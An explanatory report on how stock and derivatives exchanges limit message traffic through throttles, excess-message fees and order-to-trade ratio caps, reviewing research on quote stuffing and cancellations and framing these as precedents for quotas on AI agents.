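# Exchange message limits and order-to-trade ratio caps as precedents for AI agent quotas

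## Orders, messages and why exchanges count them

A message limit restricts the instructions a trader may send to an exchange. Stock exchanges have used such limits for years, as have derivatives exchanges, where people trade contracts whose value depends on some other asset. Exchanges limit messages because computer programs can send thousands of instructions, few of which end in a trade. Some exchanges cap the rate at which instructions arrive, some charge for them, and some limit how many a trader may send relative to the number of trades. Exchanges have worked on this problem for longer than operators of online services, who face a comparable one with AI agents. These are AI systems that take actions through software on someone's behalf with little step-by-step direction.

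### One order and its messages

For each share an exchange keeps an order book, a list of the orders that have not yet traded. The book for an invented share might look like this:

| Side | Price (euros) | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 10.04 | 500 |
| Sell | 10.03 | 400 |
| Sell | 10.02 | 200 |
| Buy | 10.00 | 300 |
| Buy | 9.99 | 400 |
| Buy | 9.98 | 600 |

All of these are limit orders, which are instructions to buy or sell a given number of shares at a given price or better. They stay in the book until someone accepts the price. A trader who does not want to wait sends a market order, which trades at once at the best price in the book.

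Suppose a broker sends an exchange a limit order to buy 100 shares at 9.99. That counts as one message. A message is any instruction a trader sends to an exchange: a new order, a change to an order or a cancellation. The 100 shares join the queue behind the 400 already at 9.99, because the exchange fills orders at the same price on a first-come, first-served basis. Nobody sells that low, so the broker sends a second message changing the price to 10.00, where the order stands behind 300 shares.

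It can end in two ways. If someone sends a market order to sell 400 shares, the first 300 go to the buyers in front and the last 100 to the broker, who has made one trade with two messages. If the price drifts upward and the broker gives up and cancels, the broker has sent three messages and made no trade at all. (Some exchanges do not allow changes. There the broker would have to cancel and start again, and each count would rise by one.)

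The broker in this story is a member, a firm admitted to trade directly on the exchange and bound by its rules. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), which sets out what trading venues must do to keep their systems sound, uses "member" more loosely, to include participants and clients. A member's messages travel over a session, a logged-in connection between the firm and the exchange, and arrive at a gateway, the exchange computer that checks them before they reach the order book. A firm may hold several sessions, so it matters whether an exchange counts messages by session or by member.

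### Spread, depth and price impact

The spread is the gap between the highest price a buyer is offering and the lowest price a seller will accept. Here it is 2 cents, or about 20 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) of the share's price. Depth is the number of shares that traders are offering to buy or sell. At the best prices, it is 300 shares to buy and 200 to sell, and over all three levels it is 1,300 and 1,100.

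A narrow spread is of limited use to a large investor if few shares are on offer at or near the best price. Someone who buys 500 shares at once takes the 200 at 10.02 and 300 of the shares at 10.03, paying 10.026 on average and leaving 10.03 as the lowest price on offer. If every sell order in the table were half as large, the spread would still be 2 cents, but the same purchase would reach up to 10.04 and cost 10.032 per share on average. This movement of the price against a trader as a result of trading is called price impact.

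Economists who study message limits track all three quantities. Friederich and Payne (2015), in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, measured depth both at the best prices and over the first five price levels. They measured price impact as the change in price from one trade before a given trade to ten trades after it. New orders can arrive during those ten trades, so the measure reflects how fast the book refills as well as how full it was.

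### Why most orders never trade

Many of the orders in a book come from market makers, traders who keep both buy and sell orders there and earn the difference between the two prices. Suppose one market maker placed both the order to buy 300 shares at 10.00 and the order to sell 200 at 10.02. If both orders trade while the share's value stays at 10.01, the firm gains one cent per share on each side.

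Then the price of a closely related share jumps, and the invented share is now worth 10.04. The offer to sell at 10.02 is out of date. Anyone who reacts before the market maker can buy 200 shares for 2 cents less than they are worth, and the market maker loses 4 euros. This kind of loss, from trading with someone who knows more or reacts faster, is called adverse selection. *The Market Maker's Dilemma* (2025) points to a mechanical fact behind it: an order waiting at the best price is certain to trade when the next price move goes against it, so the market maker's orders fill most reliably when the trade is unfavourable.

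Market makers limit their risk by cancelling and replacing orders. Citadel Securities' *Why Restricting Cancel Rates Can Increase Bid Ask Spreads* (2021) compares a limit order to an option given to everyone else in the market, with the spread as the market maker's payment for the risk, and concludes that faster markets need more cancellations. Citadel Securities is a large market maker with an obvious interest in cancelling freely, but the argument does not depend on that interest, and academic work has made it more precise.

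Khomyn and Putniņš (2021), in *Algos gone wild*, model a market maker who must decide which sources of information to watch, such as the prices of related shares or the same share's price on another exchange. Suppose a source changes *s* times a minute, and a fraction *q* of those changes would make the market maker want new prices. Market orders arrive *m* times a minute. Trading at an out-of-date price costs *k*, and processing one change in the source costs *c*. Watching the source pays if

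*m* × [*sq* / (*m* + *sq*)] × *k* > *s* × *c*

The fraction in square brackets is the probability that a useful change came before a given market order, so the left side is the loss avoided per minute and the right side is the cost of avoiding it. If *k* is the 4 euros from the example, one market order arrives a minute, and a source changes 100 times a minute, 30 of them usefully, the loss avoided is 30/31 of 4 euros, or about 3.87 euros a minute. Watching the source is then worthwhile if processing each change costs less than 3.9 cents. Between 1998 and 2018, the years Khomyn and Putniņš study, processor speeds rose 14-fold and the cost of storing data fell by a factor of 2,000. Sources that had been too expensive to watch became worth watching, and each one added messages.

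The market maker sends two messages after each useful change, one to adjust the buying price and one to adjust the selling price, and two more after each trade. Messages per trade are therefore (2*sq* + 2*m*) / *m*, which is 62 in the example. If market orders arrive only every second minute, the figure rises to 122, even though the market maker's behaviour has not changed. Splitting trading between exchanges has a similar effect. A market maker who sends 600 messages to each of two exchanges, and makes nine trades on the first and one on the second, has about 67 messages per trade on the first and 600 on the second.

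In the last quarter of 2013, 95.6% of the events that removed all or part of a waiting order in company shares were cancellations and 4.4% were trades, according to *Equity Market Speed Relative to Order Placement*, from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator. That is about 22 cancellations for every trade. The figures exclude the New York Stock Exchange and its smaller sister market. The ratio was 9.8 for orders placed at the best price and 117 for those more than half a per cent away. The value of an exchange-traded product, a fund whose own shares trade on an exchange, follows the prices of whatever it holds. The SEC's *Trade to Order Volume Ratios* observes that traders reprice their orders in such a product as those prices move, whether or not anyone trades it.

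### The order-to-trade ratio and the three devices

In its simplest form, the order-to-trade ratio is the number of orders or messages a trader sends divided by the number of trades they make. The European Union's version subtracts one from the result.

The ratio depends on which messages an exchange counts. Suppose the broker in the earlier example sends two orders in a day, changes the price of the first, which then trades, and changes and then cancels the second. That makes five messages and one trade, a ratio of 5. If the exchange counts only new orders, the ratio is 2. The cancel-to-trade ratio, which the SEC's *U.S. ETP Cancel to Trade Ratio* defines as a day's cancellations of displayed orders divided by trades, would be 1. The British Government Office for Science's *Order to trade ratios and their impact on Italian stock market quality*, a pilot study from July 2012, found that the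 Milan exchange counted only new orders, whereas the American exchange Direct Edge planned to count changes and cancellations too. A cap of 100 may therefore be much tighter on an exchange that counts all three than on one that counts only new orders.

The ratio also depends on the period over which it is measured. A firm that sends 5,000 messages and makes 10 trades on Monday has a ratio of 500. If it sends 1,000 messages and makes 50 trades on Tuesday, its ratio for the two days together is 100. A longer period makes the limit weaker because the firm has more room to offset a burst of messages with a quiet spell.

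Exchanges control message traffic in three ways. A throttle is a hard limit on messages per unit of time, which the exchange enforces by delaying or rejecting messages or by disconnecting the sender. An excess-message fee is a charge on messages above a free allowance or above a set order-to-trade ratio. A ratio cap limits messages relative to trades, so a firm may send as many messages as it likes if it also trades enough. These methods overlap in practice, most often where an exchange enforces a ratio by charging a fee.

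### How to tell what a limit did

Markets change from month to month for reasons that have nothing to do with message limits. If depth falls after an exchange introduces a fee, the fee may be to blame, or a bad month for shares everywhere. Economists deal with this by difference-in-differences: they compare the change in a group that a rule affects with the change in a similar group it does not affect. Here are four invented numbers for average depth, in shares:

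| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange with the new fee | 1,000 | 700 | −300 |
| Exchange without it | 900 | 800 | −100 |

Depth fell by 300 shares on the exchange with the fee and by 100 on the exchange without it. The first exchange would presumably have lost 100 shares anyway, so the estimated effect of the fee is a fall of 200 shares. The two exchanges started at different depths, but the estimate does not require them to start at the same one.

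Researchers usually obtain the same number from an equation, here

depth = 900 + 100*F* − 100*A* − 200(*F* × *A*)

where *F* is 1 for the exchange with the fee and 0 for the other, and *A* is 1 after the fee began and 0 before. Only the last term applies solely to the exchange with the fee after the fee began, so its coefficient, −200, is the effect. Friederich and Payne estimate an equation of this kind with further terms for how much each share's price swings, how much it trades, the company's market value and the smallest permitted price step.

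The method assumes that, without the rule, both groups would have changed by the same amount. No one can check this directly. The method fails if another event affects only one of the groups in the same weeks, or if the rule also affects the comparison group. For example, if traders moved their orders from the first exchange to the second to escape the fee, depth on the second would rise, and the method would overstate the damage.

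### Why regulators acted

Regulators have given two reasons for limiting messages. Giuseppe Vegas, head of the Italian securities regulator Consob, gave both on 26 June 2012, when he spoke to the Italian Senate's finance committee about high-frequency traders. These are firms whose programs trade at very high speed, usually with many orders and short holding times. Friederich and Payne translate the central passages. Vegas warned that such firms can suddenly cancel orders before anyone trades with them, which misleads others about the order book's real depth and makes manipulation easier. He also said that growth in the number of orders and in the order-to-trade ratio could endanger regular trading because exchange systems have limited capacity and reliability. In the Italian text (Consob 2012), he said high-frequency trading might amplify a fall, but he did not call it the main cause of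 the market's volatility at the time.

The capacity argument is easier to document. Every message uses some of the computing power of the exchange and of everyone who receives its data. The European Commission requires venues to test, before introducing or updating a trading system, that it will keep working if the number of messages rises significantly. Regulators also pay for message traffic. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) reports that the feed carrying American options prices had a median of 8.8 billion quotes a day in January 2017 and 243.8 billion in March 2025. The consolidated audit trail is the database American regulators use to reconstruct trading. Its 2016 plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, and in 2024 it took in 154 trillion. The SEC had estimated its running cost at about $55.8 million a year, but the initial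 budget for 2025 was over $248 million. The SEC attributes the increase partly to message traffic.

Manipulation is harder to define. The worry covers both quote stuffing, in which a trader sends and cancels very many orders in a short time to slow others' systems or data feeds, and orders meant to deceive. In the small book, a manipulator who wants to buy cheaply could enter three orders to sell 2,000 shares each, at 10.03, 10.04 and 10.05. The shares on offer rise from 1,100 to 7,100, and a nervous owner sells quickly to the manipulator's buy order at 10.01. The manipulator then cancels the three sell orders. Regulators call this layering or spoofing.

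The two reasons, capacity and manipulation, lead to different rules. The Government Office for Science study noted that trading firms and some exchanges welcomed ratio limits as discipline for badly written programs that waste bandwidth, a problem closer to spam than to fraud, while regulators hoped the same limits would curb abuse. An exchange protecting its capacity only needs to count messages, regardless of who sends them or why. A count is a poor guide to manipulation, however. The manipulator above sent seven messages and made one trade, a ratio of 7, while the honest market maker in the model had a ratio of 62.

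A high ratio can still be a reason to look more closely, if one knows what is normal for that share. Khomyn and Putniņš used their model to estimate the ratio that ordinary market making would produce for each American share, day and exchange in 2018, and 17% of the actual ratios were higher. The rest, including many that look extreme, were no higher than a market maker would generate by protecting itself from out-of-date prices. The higher ratios were not necessarily abusive, because a model with one simplified market maker will miss some legitimate reasons for sending messages.

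## What floods of orders do to other traders

An exchange's computers can handle only so many messages at once and the rest must wait, so one trader's messages can delay another's. Economists who have measured sudden bursts of orders in American shares agree that trading conditions are worse around them. It is harder to show that the bursts are deliberate or that they cause the worse conditions.

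### How a burst causes delay

Suppose a gateway can process 100,000 messages a second and normally receives 60,000. A firm then sends 12,000 orders and cancellations in 50 milliseconds. With the usual traffic, 15,000 messages arrive in that time, but the gateway can process only 5,000. The other 10,000 form a queue, so a message that arrives at the end of the burst waits 100 milliseconds. Because ordinary messages keep arriving, the queue shrinks by only 40,000 messages a second and takes another 250 milliseconds to clear. The burst therefore disrupts trading for 300 milliseconds in total.

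More generally, if messages arrive at a rate *a* for *T* seconds and the gateway can process *c* a second, the delay at the end of the burst is

(*a* − *c*) × *T* / *c*

as long as *a* is larger than *c*. If the firm had spread its 12,000 messages over a minute, they would have added only 200 a second and delayed nobody.

A trader can profit from congestion only if it delays them less than it delays others. A market maker whose offer is out of date needs to cancel it before someone else accepts it, and a tenth of a second is a long time in that race. However, the rival's order waits in the same queue, so if the gateway handles messages strictly in order, the delay does not change who wins.

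One way a flood of orders can affect other traders is by giving them more data to process. The exchange publishes changes to the order book on a data feed, and every firm that follows the feed must process them to know the current prices. The sender already knows that its own burst means nothing. Egginton, Van Ness and Van Ness (2016), in *Quote Stuffing*, credit this argument to the economist Jonathan Brogaard. They add that a burst may make one exchange lag behind the others, so that a fast trader can deal at out-of-date prices.

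Fast traders can also profit from seeing prices sooner. American exchanges send their best prices to a shared system, the Securities Information Processor, which combines them into one national feed. High-frequency traders instead take data directly from each exchange and work out the best national price themselves. *Quote Stuffing and Market Quality* (Gao and Mizrach, 2017) cites earlier research which found that the two views differ several times a second in active shares, usually for one or two milliseconds. When the shared feed falls further behind, firms with direct data have longer to trade against people who still see the old price. The gap also exists on quiet days, so a firm can exploit it without sending a burst of orders. In January 2017 the SEC fined Citadel Securities $22.6 million over two algorithms that, in Gao and Mizrach's account, exploited this gap.

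Congestion is an example of what economists call an externality, a harm that falls on people other than the one who causes it. Unless the exchange charges for messages, the firm pays almost nothing to send 12,000 of them, and everyone behind it waits just as long whether or not it meant to delay them.

### How common bursts are

Egginton and colleagues found short, intense spikes in quoting activity on every trading day, and over 74% of securities listed on American exchanges had at least one during 2010. During a spike, traders placed and cancelled substantially more orders, and the orders became smaller and stayed in the book for less time. Trading also became more expensive, and short-term price swings grew.

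The 74% figure is easy to misread because it includes any security that had even one spike in the year. Gao and Mizrach give a better idea of how often bursts happen. They searched Nasdaq's message records for 2008 to 2016, covering about 7,000 securities a day, for minutes with an exceptional number of fast cancellations, where linked messages about an order were no more than 50 milliseconds apart.

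Gao and Mizrach counted a minute as an episode only if a share had at least 500 fast cancellations and that number was at least 30 standard deviations above its average for the same minute over the previous 22 trading days. (The standard deviation measures how much a number usually varies.) A share that normally had 20 fast cancellations at 10:15, with a standard deviation of 20, would need 620. Gao and Mizrach dropped any share that Reuters had written about that day, the day before or the day after.

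Even with this strict test, Gao and Mizrach found an average of 673 episodes a day in 2008 and 917 in 2011. The number then fell to 30% of the 2008 level in 2013 to 2016. They counted the buy and sell sides of the book separately, so there were over 5 million chances for an episode each day. At the 2011 peak, about one in 5,800 of those chances produced one. Episodes were therefore rare in any particular share, even though the market as a whole had hundreds a day.

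Gao and Mizrach compared the minute after each burst with the same minute on the previous day. The table gives the 90th percentile on Nasdaq, the level that only a tenth of cases exceed.

| Measure | Previous day | After a burst |
|---|---|---|
| Range of buying prices within the minute | 43.0 basis points | 111.4 basis points |
| Spread | 121.4 basis points | 154.6 basis points |

The median spread rose much less, from 20.0 to 23.4 basis points. Spreads and price swings also rose on the other exchanges that Gao and Mizrach examined, although they had identified the bursts only on Nasdaq.

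This comparison does not establish that the bursts caused the damage. Suppose a large investor starts selling, or the price of a related share jumps, and Reuters does not report it. Market makers will cancel and replace their orders more often and demand a wider spread because trading has become riskier. The burst and the wider spread then have the same cause. Measuring conditions a minute later does not solve the problem, since the disturbance may not be over.

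Trading volume rose during the bursts, though it should have fallen if they kept other people from trading. It rose even in 98 episodes in which traders cancelled more than 100,000 orders in a minute. Gao and Mizrach suspect that high-frequency traders send the cancellations to create trading opportunities. They estimate that each extra 1,000 cancellations went with 420 more shares of high-frequency trading, which fits their suspicion but would also fit a market in which fast firms were reacting to real events.

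### Shared channels and measured delays

The economists Jiading Gai, Chen Yao and Mao Ye used Nasdaq's data channels to look for quote stuffing. In 2010 Nasdaq sent out data on its 2,377 stocks over six channels and assigned each stock to a channel by the first letter of its ticker symbol. The first channel carried symbols beginning with A or B, and the last carried those beginning with S to Z. Stocks with neighbouring initials have no obvious reason to be busy at the same time unless the whole market is busy. But a trader who wanted to slow down one channel might flood several of its stocks with orders at once.

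*Know Thy Model*, a critical blog post by Zachary David, describes how the test worked. Gai, Yao and Ye counted the messages in each stock for every minute of 55 trading days between March and June 2010. For each stock, they added up the traffic in the rest of its channel, removed the part that market-wide traffic could explain, and tested whether the remainder helped predict the stock's own traffic. As a check, they repeated this with the five channels the stock did not use. Stocks tended to be busy at the same time as others on their own channel, which is what stuffing would produce.

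David called for the paper to be retracted, objecting that random numbers could produce the same result. He simulated six channels of 396 stocks each, with random message counts. When all the stocks were alike, the test showed no effect. He then made some stocks much busier than others and, each simulated day, picked between 1 and 30 additional stocks to be busy. The test now gave positive results about as large as those in the paper, even though the simulation included no stuffing.

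The simulation does not support such a strong conclusion. As David describes it, he chose how many stocks in a channel would be busy that day and then which ones. A stock was therefore more likely to be busy on days when many others on its channel were busy too. David had thus built in a shared channel effect, which is what the test is supposed to find. If stocks had become busy independently, the test should have found nothing, as it did in his first run. The simulation shows that the test cannot identify the cause of a channel effect, but it does not explain why real stocks with neighbouring initials would have one. It also does not address two other tests by Gai, Yao and Ye.

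David's other objections are better. The test counted messages that led to trades, whereas quote stuffing consists of orders that do not trade. A firm seeking an advantage in one stock would also have reason to flood every channel except that stock's own, so it is unclear why its messages should be concentrated on a single channel. A simpler limitation is that the test looks at whether stocks are busy together, not whether messages on a crowded channel arrive late.

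Gao and Mizrach measured delay on the national feed, not on Nasdaq's channels. From August 2015, American market data included the time at which an exchange reported each quote, so they could calculate how long the shared processor took to pass it on. In 2015, an extra millisecond of delay was associated with at least 60,000 additional messages across Nasdaq. During a burst, the same delay was associated with fewer than 700 fast messages in the affected stock.

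However, the relationship was statistically significant in only about 15% of cases in 2015 and 11% to 14% in 2016. In shares with more than five bursts in a day, the figures were 30% and 26%. If Gao and Mizrach used the conventional 5% threshold, chance alone would produce significant results in about 5% of cases. So some bursts probably did slow the feed, but in most cases there was no clear sign of it. Gao and Mizrach say that delays send some orders to exchanges that no longer have the best price, and that the harm is hard to quantify.

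### Why honest traders cancel so much

Traders cancelled 5% of orders in 1990, 9% in 1994–1995 and more than 94% in 2018, according to figures in *Fast and slow cancellations and trader behavior*. About half of the quotes in 2018 lasted less than half a second. Cancelling is too widespread to be mainly abuse. Khomyn and Putniņš attribute part of the growth in cancellations to trading being split among more exchanges.

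In their model, a market maker posts copies of the same offers on all of them, not knowing where the next customer will appear, so exchanges with fewer trades have higher ratios. If an exchange has a fraction *p* of all the trades, its ratio of messages to trades is

(2*sq* + 2*m*) / (*p* × *m*)

where, as before, *sq* is the number of useful price changes a minute and *m* the number of market orders. With 30 useful changes and one market order a minute, the ratio was 62 on a single exchange. It is 124 on an exchange with half the trades and 6,200 on one with 1% of them. For comparison, Gao and Mizrach found 6,473 cancellations per trade at the 90th percentile of the bursts they studied in 2008.

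Order-to-trade ratios differ less across real exchanges than the model predicts. Khomyn and Putniņš report an average ratio of 41 on the New York Stock Exchange, which had 41% of the trading in their sample, and 158 on Nasdaq's Philadelphia exchange, which had 0.9%. Market makers seem to post offers on several exchanges but not on all of them. The ratios still differ in the predicted direction, and a security's ratio was about 8% higher for each additional exchange on which it traded.

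Most of these results are correlations, but one comes closer to an experiment. On 24 January 2002 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) began to let traders see the orders in its book, while Nasdaq changed nothing. Khomyn and Putniņš used difference-in-differences to compare stocks by the share of their trading that took place on the NYSE. The order-to-trade ratio rose more in stocks with a larger share. Traders had more information to react to, and they sent more messages.

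Copied offers also explain the common complaint that shares on offer disappear as soon as an investor starts buying. Malinova and Park (2017), in *"Modern" Market Makers*, found that a high-frequency trader cancelled an order on another exchange within five milliseconds of almost half of all trades. A market maker who has offered the same 200 shares on three exchanges, and has just sold them on one, has good reason to withdraw the other two offers, even though this looks like a trick to the investor.

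Björn Hagströmer and Lars Nordén used data from the exchange operator Nasdaq-OMX that identified the firm behind each order. According to Friederich and Payne, Hagströmer and Nordén found that market making was 63% or 72% of high-frequency business, depending on the period, and over 80% of the orders that high-frequency traders sent. Market makers also had higher order-to-trade ratios than other high-frequency traders, so a limit on messages or ratios is likely to affect them first. These figures do not rule out quote stuffing, because bursts are brief and could easily fit within the remaining orders, and a firm that mostly makes markets could also stuff occasionally.

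### What a message count leaves out

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported an attack on the White House. At 13:10 that day, Nasdaq's feed carried more than 8.2 million messages in one minute, the highest number in Gao and Mizrach's nine years of data. Traders had good reason to change their prices until they knew the report was false. Bursts of messages can also start without any news. Egginton and colleagues describe two programs that keep changing their quotes in response to each other.

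A deliberate flood of the same size would use as much capacity and could cause the same delay. To establish that it was deliberate, an investigator would need to know who sent the messages, what that firm traded while others waited, and whether anything had happened to justify new prices. Nasdaq's public feed lets market makers post orders anonymously, so a burst in the data might come from one firm or from many.

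Enforcement cases add little evidence on quote stuffing. In 2014, Friederich and Payne knew of only three successful prosecutions of firms considered high-frequency traders. In one of them, an American industry regulator fined Trillium Brokerage Services and nine of its traders $2.26 million in 2010 over accusations of layering, not quote stuffing.

Actual order-to-trade ratios exceeded Khomyn and Putniņš's benchmark in 17% of 715 cases, each covering one stock on one day in November 2018. They call the benchmark conservative because it assumes that the market maker watches only one source, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. A market maker who watched more sources would send more messages.

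But the benchmark also assumes that the market maker posts offers on every exchange where the share trades. The paper's results suggest that this assumption fails beyond about four exchanges, so the benchmark may be too generous for shares that trade on more than that. The paper also counts only changes at the best prices, so the benchmark would miss a flood of orders a few cents away.

A benchmark that works for one security may be useless for another. In Khomyn and Putniņš's sample, the average order-to-trade ratio between 1998 and 2018 was about 17 for shares and 349 for exchange-traded funds. A single cap set at the funds' average would let a trader in an ordinary share send about twenty times the usual number of messages per trade.

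## Hard limits on messages per session

A throttle, or hard limit on message rates, does not depend on the number of trades, so an exchange that uses one does not have to decide what order-to-trade ratio is normal for each security. It also protects directly against congestion because it acts at the gateway. However, market makers send most of their messages just after prices move, so a throttle restricts how fast they can update their quotes when the old ones are most likely to lose money.

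### Three ways to count

Suppose a session may send 100 messages a second. The exchange still has to decide when a second begins.

The simplest method is a fixed window, in which the gateway counts messages and resets the count to zero at the start of each clock second. HKEX's *Orion Central Gateway (OCG)* describes how Hong Kong's exchange operator does this. The exchange allots capacity in units called throttles, each worth two messages a second. If a firm with four throttles sends 12 messages between 10:23:36 and 10:23:37, the gateway accepts the first eight and rejects the last four.

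A fixed one-second window allows bursts of up to twice the limit. A session with a limit of 100 can send 100 messages in the last millisecond of one second and 100 more in the first millisecond of the next. A firm that tries to stay within its limit can also have messages rejected. In another of HKEX's examples, a firm with a limit of eight sends eight messages in one second and one in the next. If its clock is slightly wrong or the network delays some of the messages, all nine may arrive within the same second on the exchange's clock, and the gateway rejects the ninth. HKEX advises firms to set their clocks by GPS and to be ready to resend rejected messages.

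With a sliding window, the gateway accepts a message only if it has accepted fewer than 100 in the previous second. Senders have no window boundary to exploit, but the gateway has to store the arrival time of each recent message. The *Operational Parameters Annex* (2025) of NEX SEF, an American platform for trading swaps, describes a rolling window of this kind.

A token bucket needs much less memory. Each token gives the right to send one message, and the gateway adds new tokens at a steady rate until the bucket is full. It stores only the number of tokens left and the time of the last update. When a message arrives at time *t*, the gateway takes these steps:

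1. Add *r* × (*t* − time of last update) tokens, where *r* is the permitted rate, and discard any above the bucket's size, *B*.
2. Record *t* as the time of the last update.
3. If the bucket holds at least one token, remove one and pass the message on.
4. If it does not, queue or reject the message.

Euronext, which runs exchanges in Paris, Amsterdam, Milan and other European cities, uses this method. According to Euronext's *Optiq OEG Throttling Mechanism* (2019), the bucket holds one second's worth of messages and is full when a session logs in. A session with a limit of 100 messages per second has a bucket of 100 tokens and gains a new one every hundredth of a second. The bucket never holds more than 100 tokens, however long the session goes without sending a message.

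A token bucket that holds *B* messages and refills at *r* messages per second lets through at most *B* + *rT* messages in any period of *T* seconds. At a refill rate of 100 per second, a session that starts with a full bucket of 100 can send 200 messages in the first second, twice its nominal rate. With a bucket of 10, it can send 110. The refill rate limits traffic over a long period, and the bucket size limits bursts, which cause queues at the gateway.

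### A market maker with 240 prices to change

Suppose a market maker has one buy order and one sell order in each of 120 shares. The market jumps, and the firm wants to change all 240 prices. Its bucket holds 100 tokens and refills at 100 a second, and the gateway queues whatever exceeds the limit. The first 100 messages pass at once. Each of the other 140 needs a new token, so the last one waits 1.4 seconds. In general, if a firm sends *n* messages together, the last one waits

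(*n* − *B*) / *r*

seconds, as long as *n* is larger than *B*.

In the meantime, anyone can trade at the old prices. Half a second after the jump, 50 of the waiting messages have passed and 90 orders are still out of date. If prices rose, the sell orders are the risky ones because they are now too cheap. A market maker who sent the messages in no particular order would have about 70 sell orders stuck in the queue. At 4 euros each, the loss from one outdated offer in the first section's example, that puts 280 euros at risk. A trader could buy from all 70 with 70 messages, which fit in a bucket of 100, so the throttle that delays the market maker would not slow the trader.

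If the market maker changes its 120 sell orders first, only 20 of them have to wait, the last for 0.2 seconds, and the amount at risk falls to 80 euros.

Queues cause further trouble if prices move again. Suppose the second jump comes half a second after the first. The gateway still holds 90 changes that the market maker no longer wants, and the 240 new ones join the queue behind them. The last of these waits 3.3 seconds.

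The wait also depends on how the exchange counts messages. The table assumes a limit of 100 messages a second under each method and a gateway that queues the excess.

| Method | Most messages accepted in any one second | Wait for the last of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 200 | 1 to 2 seconds |
| Sliding window | 100 | 2 seconds |
| Token bucket | 200 | 1.4 seconds |

With the fixed window, the wait depends on how soon the next clock second begins. The sliding window protects the exchange best against bursts but gives the market maker the longest certain wait.

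Some exchanges reduce the problem by letting market makers put many quotes into one message. A firm that can reprice ten shares at a time may need only 12 messages instead of 240.

### What happens to the excess

Euronext lets each firm choose, when it logs in, whether the gateway should queue or reject messages above the limit. The queue can hold five seconds' worth of messages. In Euronext's example, a session with a limit of 100 messages per second sends 650 at once. The gateway processes 100 immediately, queues 500 and rejects 50, then takes five seconds to clear the queue.

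Queueing is convenient for a firm whose messages are not urgent, because it does not have to resend them. But the firm learns that a message was delayed only from a flag in the exchange's acknowledgement, after the message has left the queue. If the connection breaks, Euronext drops the queue without acknowledging or rejecting the messages in it, and the firm must work out which instructions never took effect.

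A firm learns immediately when a message is rejected. A market maker can then check the latest prices and resend only the changes that still matter, which would have avoided the 90 useless messages in the example. To benefit, it needs software that can choose quickly. It also has to match each rejection to the right order, because Euronext's rejection messages give the message's sequence number but not the order's.

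Exchanges reserve disconnection for extreme cases, such as a faulty program that keeps sending messages. NEX SEF rejects messages above one threshold and ends the connection above a higher one. Euronext immediately disconnects a session that sends several times its permitted rate and blocks it from reconnecting for three seconds (15 in an earlier version of the rules). If this keeps happening, staff contact the firm and may suspend its access.

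Three seconds is a long time for a market maker to be unable to cancel its orders. Some exchanges therefore offer to cancel a firm's orders when its session ends. CME Group, the Chicago derivatives exchange operator, does this when one of its safeguards logs a session out. According to its *CME Globex Market Segment Gateway Safeguards*, it tries to cancel the waiting orders of every session registered for the service but does not guarantee success.

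When CME Group closes a session's port because of harmful behaviour, it also charges US$1,000 a day for that session, up to US$10,000 per incident.

### Whether cancellations should count

On Euronext, every order, change and cancellation uses a token. One argument for exempting cancellations is that market makers need them to limit losses from outdated offers. Another is that a firm with a faulty program needs to be able to withdraw its orders after using up its allowance.

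But a cancellation takes up the gateway's time just as a new order does, and quote stuffing depends on sending both. This objection is weaker if the exchange still limits new orders. Each order can be cancelled only once, so a firm that enters at most 100 orders a second can send no more than 100 valid cancellations a second in the long run, and the exemption would at most double its traffic. The limit on new orders would not prevent bursts, because the firm could build up thousands of orders over an hour and cancel them all together. A broken program might also send endless cancellations for orders that no longer exist.

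CME Group's *Messaging Controls* sets separate limits for a three-second window: 500 for new orders and changes, and 1,000 for cancellations. Messages that fail certain validity checks count towards the smaller limit, so that limit may catch some of the cancellations from a broken program.

Because a price change counts as a new order, a market maker under pressure has reason to cancel first and quote again later. It can also cancel many orders with a single message, which is the quickest way to respond to a sudden price move but removes offers that were still good along with the bad ones.

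CME Group separately counts messages that carry many quotes and limits them to 400 a second, averaged over three seconds. If a session exceeds the limit, CME Group rejects further messages of this type and tries to cancel all the session's waiting quotes. Cancelling them protects the market maker from trading at old prices, but it also removes the quotes when others may badly want to trade.

A separate, higher limit for cancellations seems better than exempting them entirely. It lets a market maker withdraw its quotes quickly but still stops a malfunctioning program.

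### Published limits

The limits differ widely, and so do the units in which exchanges express them.

| Exchange | Limit on one session | How it counts | Response to excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| CME Group | 500 new orders and changes; 1,000 cancellations | Three-second window that starts with the first message | Rejects; disconnects above 750 and 1,500 |
| Euronext, shares | Up to 200 messages a second; 400 for market makers | Token bucket | Queues or rejects, then disconnects |
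| HKEX, shares | 2 messages a second for each throttle the firm holds | Clock second | Rejects; disconnects after a severe breach |

Euronext's limits come from its *Order Entry Gateway Sessions Fee Guide* (2026). They apply to each partition, a physically separate part of the trading system that handles some of the securities. A session with a rate of 100 messages a second on a segment with four partitions can send 400 messages a second in total, but no more than 100 to any one partition. If the 120 shares in the repricing example were spread evenly over four partitions, each partition would receive 60 messages and no message would have to wait.

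It is unclear whether CME Group's limits are counts over three seconds or rates per second. The trading-technology blog hftadvisory points out that CME describes a count that resets after three seconds, but also writes that rejections stop once the number of messages per second falls below the threshold. With a limit of 500, a session can send an average of about 167 new orders a second under the first reading and 500 under the second. A firm that designs its software around the wrong reading will either waste capacity or have messages rejected.

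Eurex, the German derivatives exchange, offers sessions with different transaction rate limits. Digital-AI-Finance's *Quick Reference*, a third-party guide, lists them as 50, 150 and 250 transactions a second.

### Capacity for sale

Euronext charges more for sessions with higher message limits. In March 2026, a standard session for shares and exchange-traded funds cost 500 euros a month plus 20 euros for each message per second of capacity, so a session limited to 100 messages per second cost 2,500 euros a month. The charge is the same whether or not the firm uses the capacity, unlike an excess-message fee.

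Market makers paid only 7 euros for each message per second. To avoid any wait in the repricing example, the firm would need a bucket of 240 tokens on a single partition. Euronext ties the bucket's size to the rate, so the firm would have to buy 240 messages a second for 2,180 euros a month, even if it needed the full amount only a few times a day. A firm with a standard session could not buy that much, because the maximum was 200.

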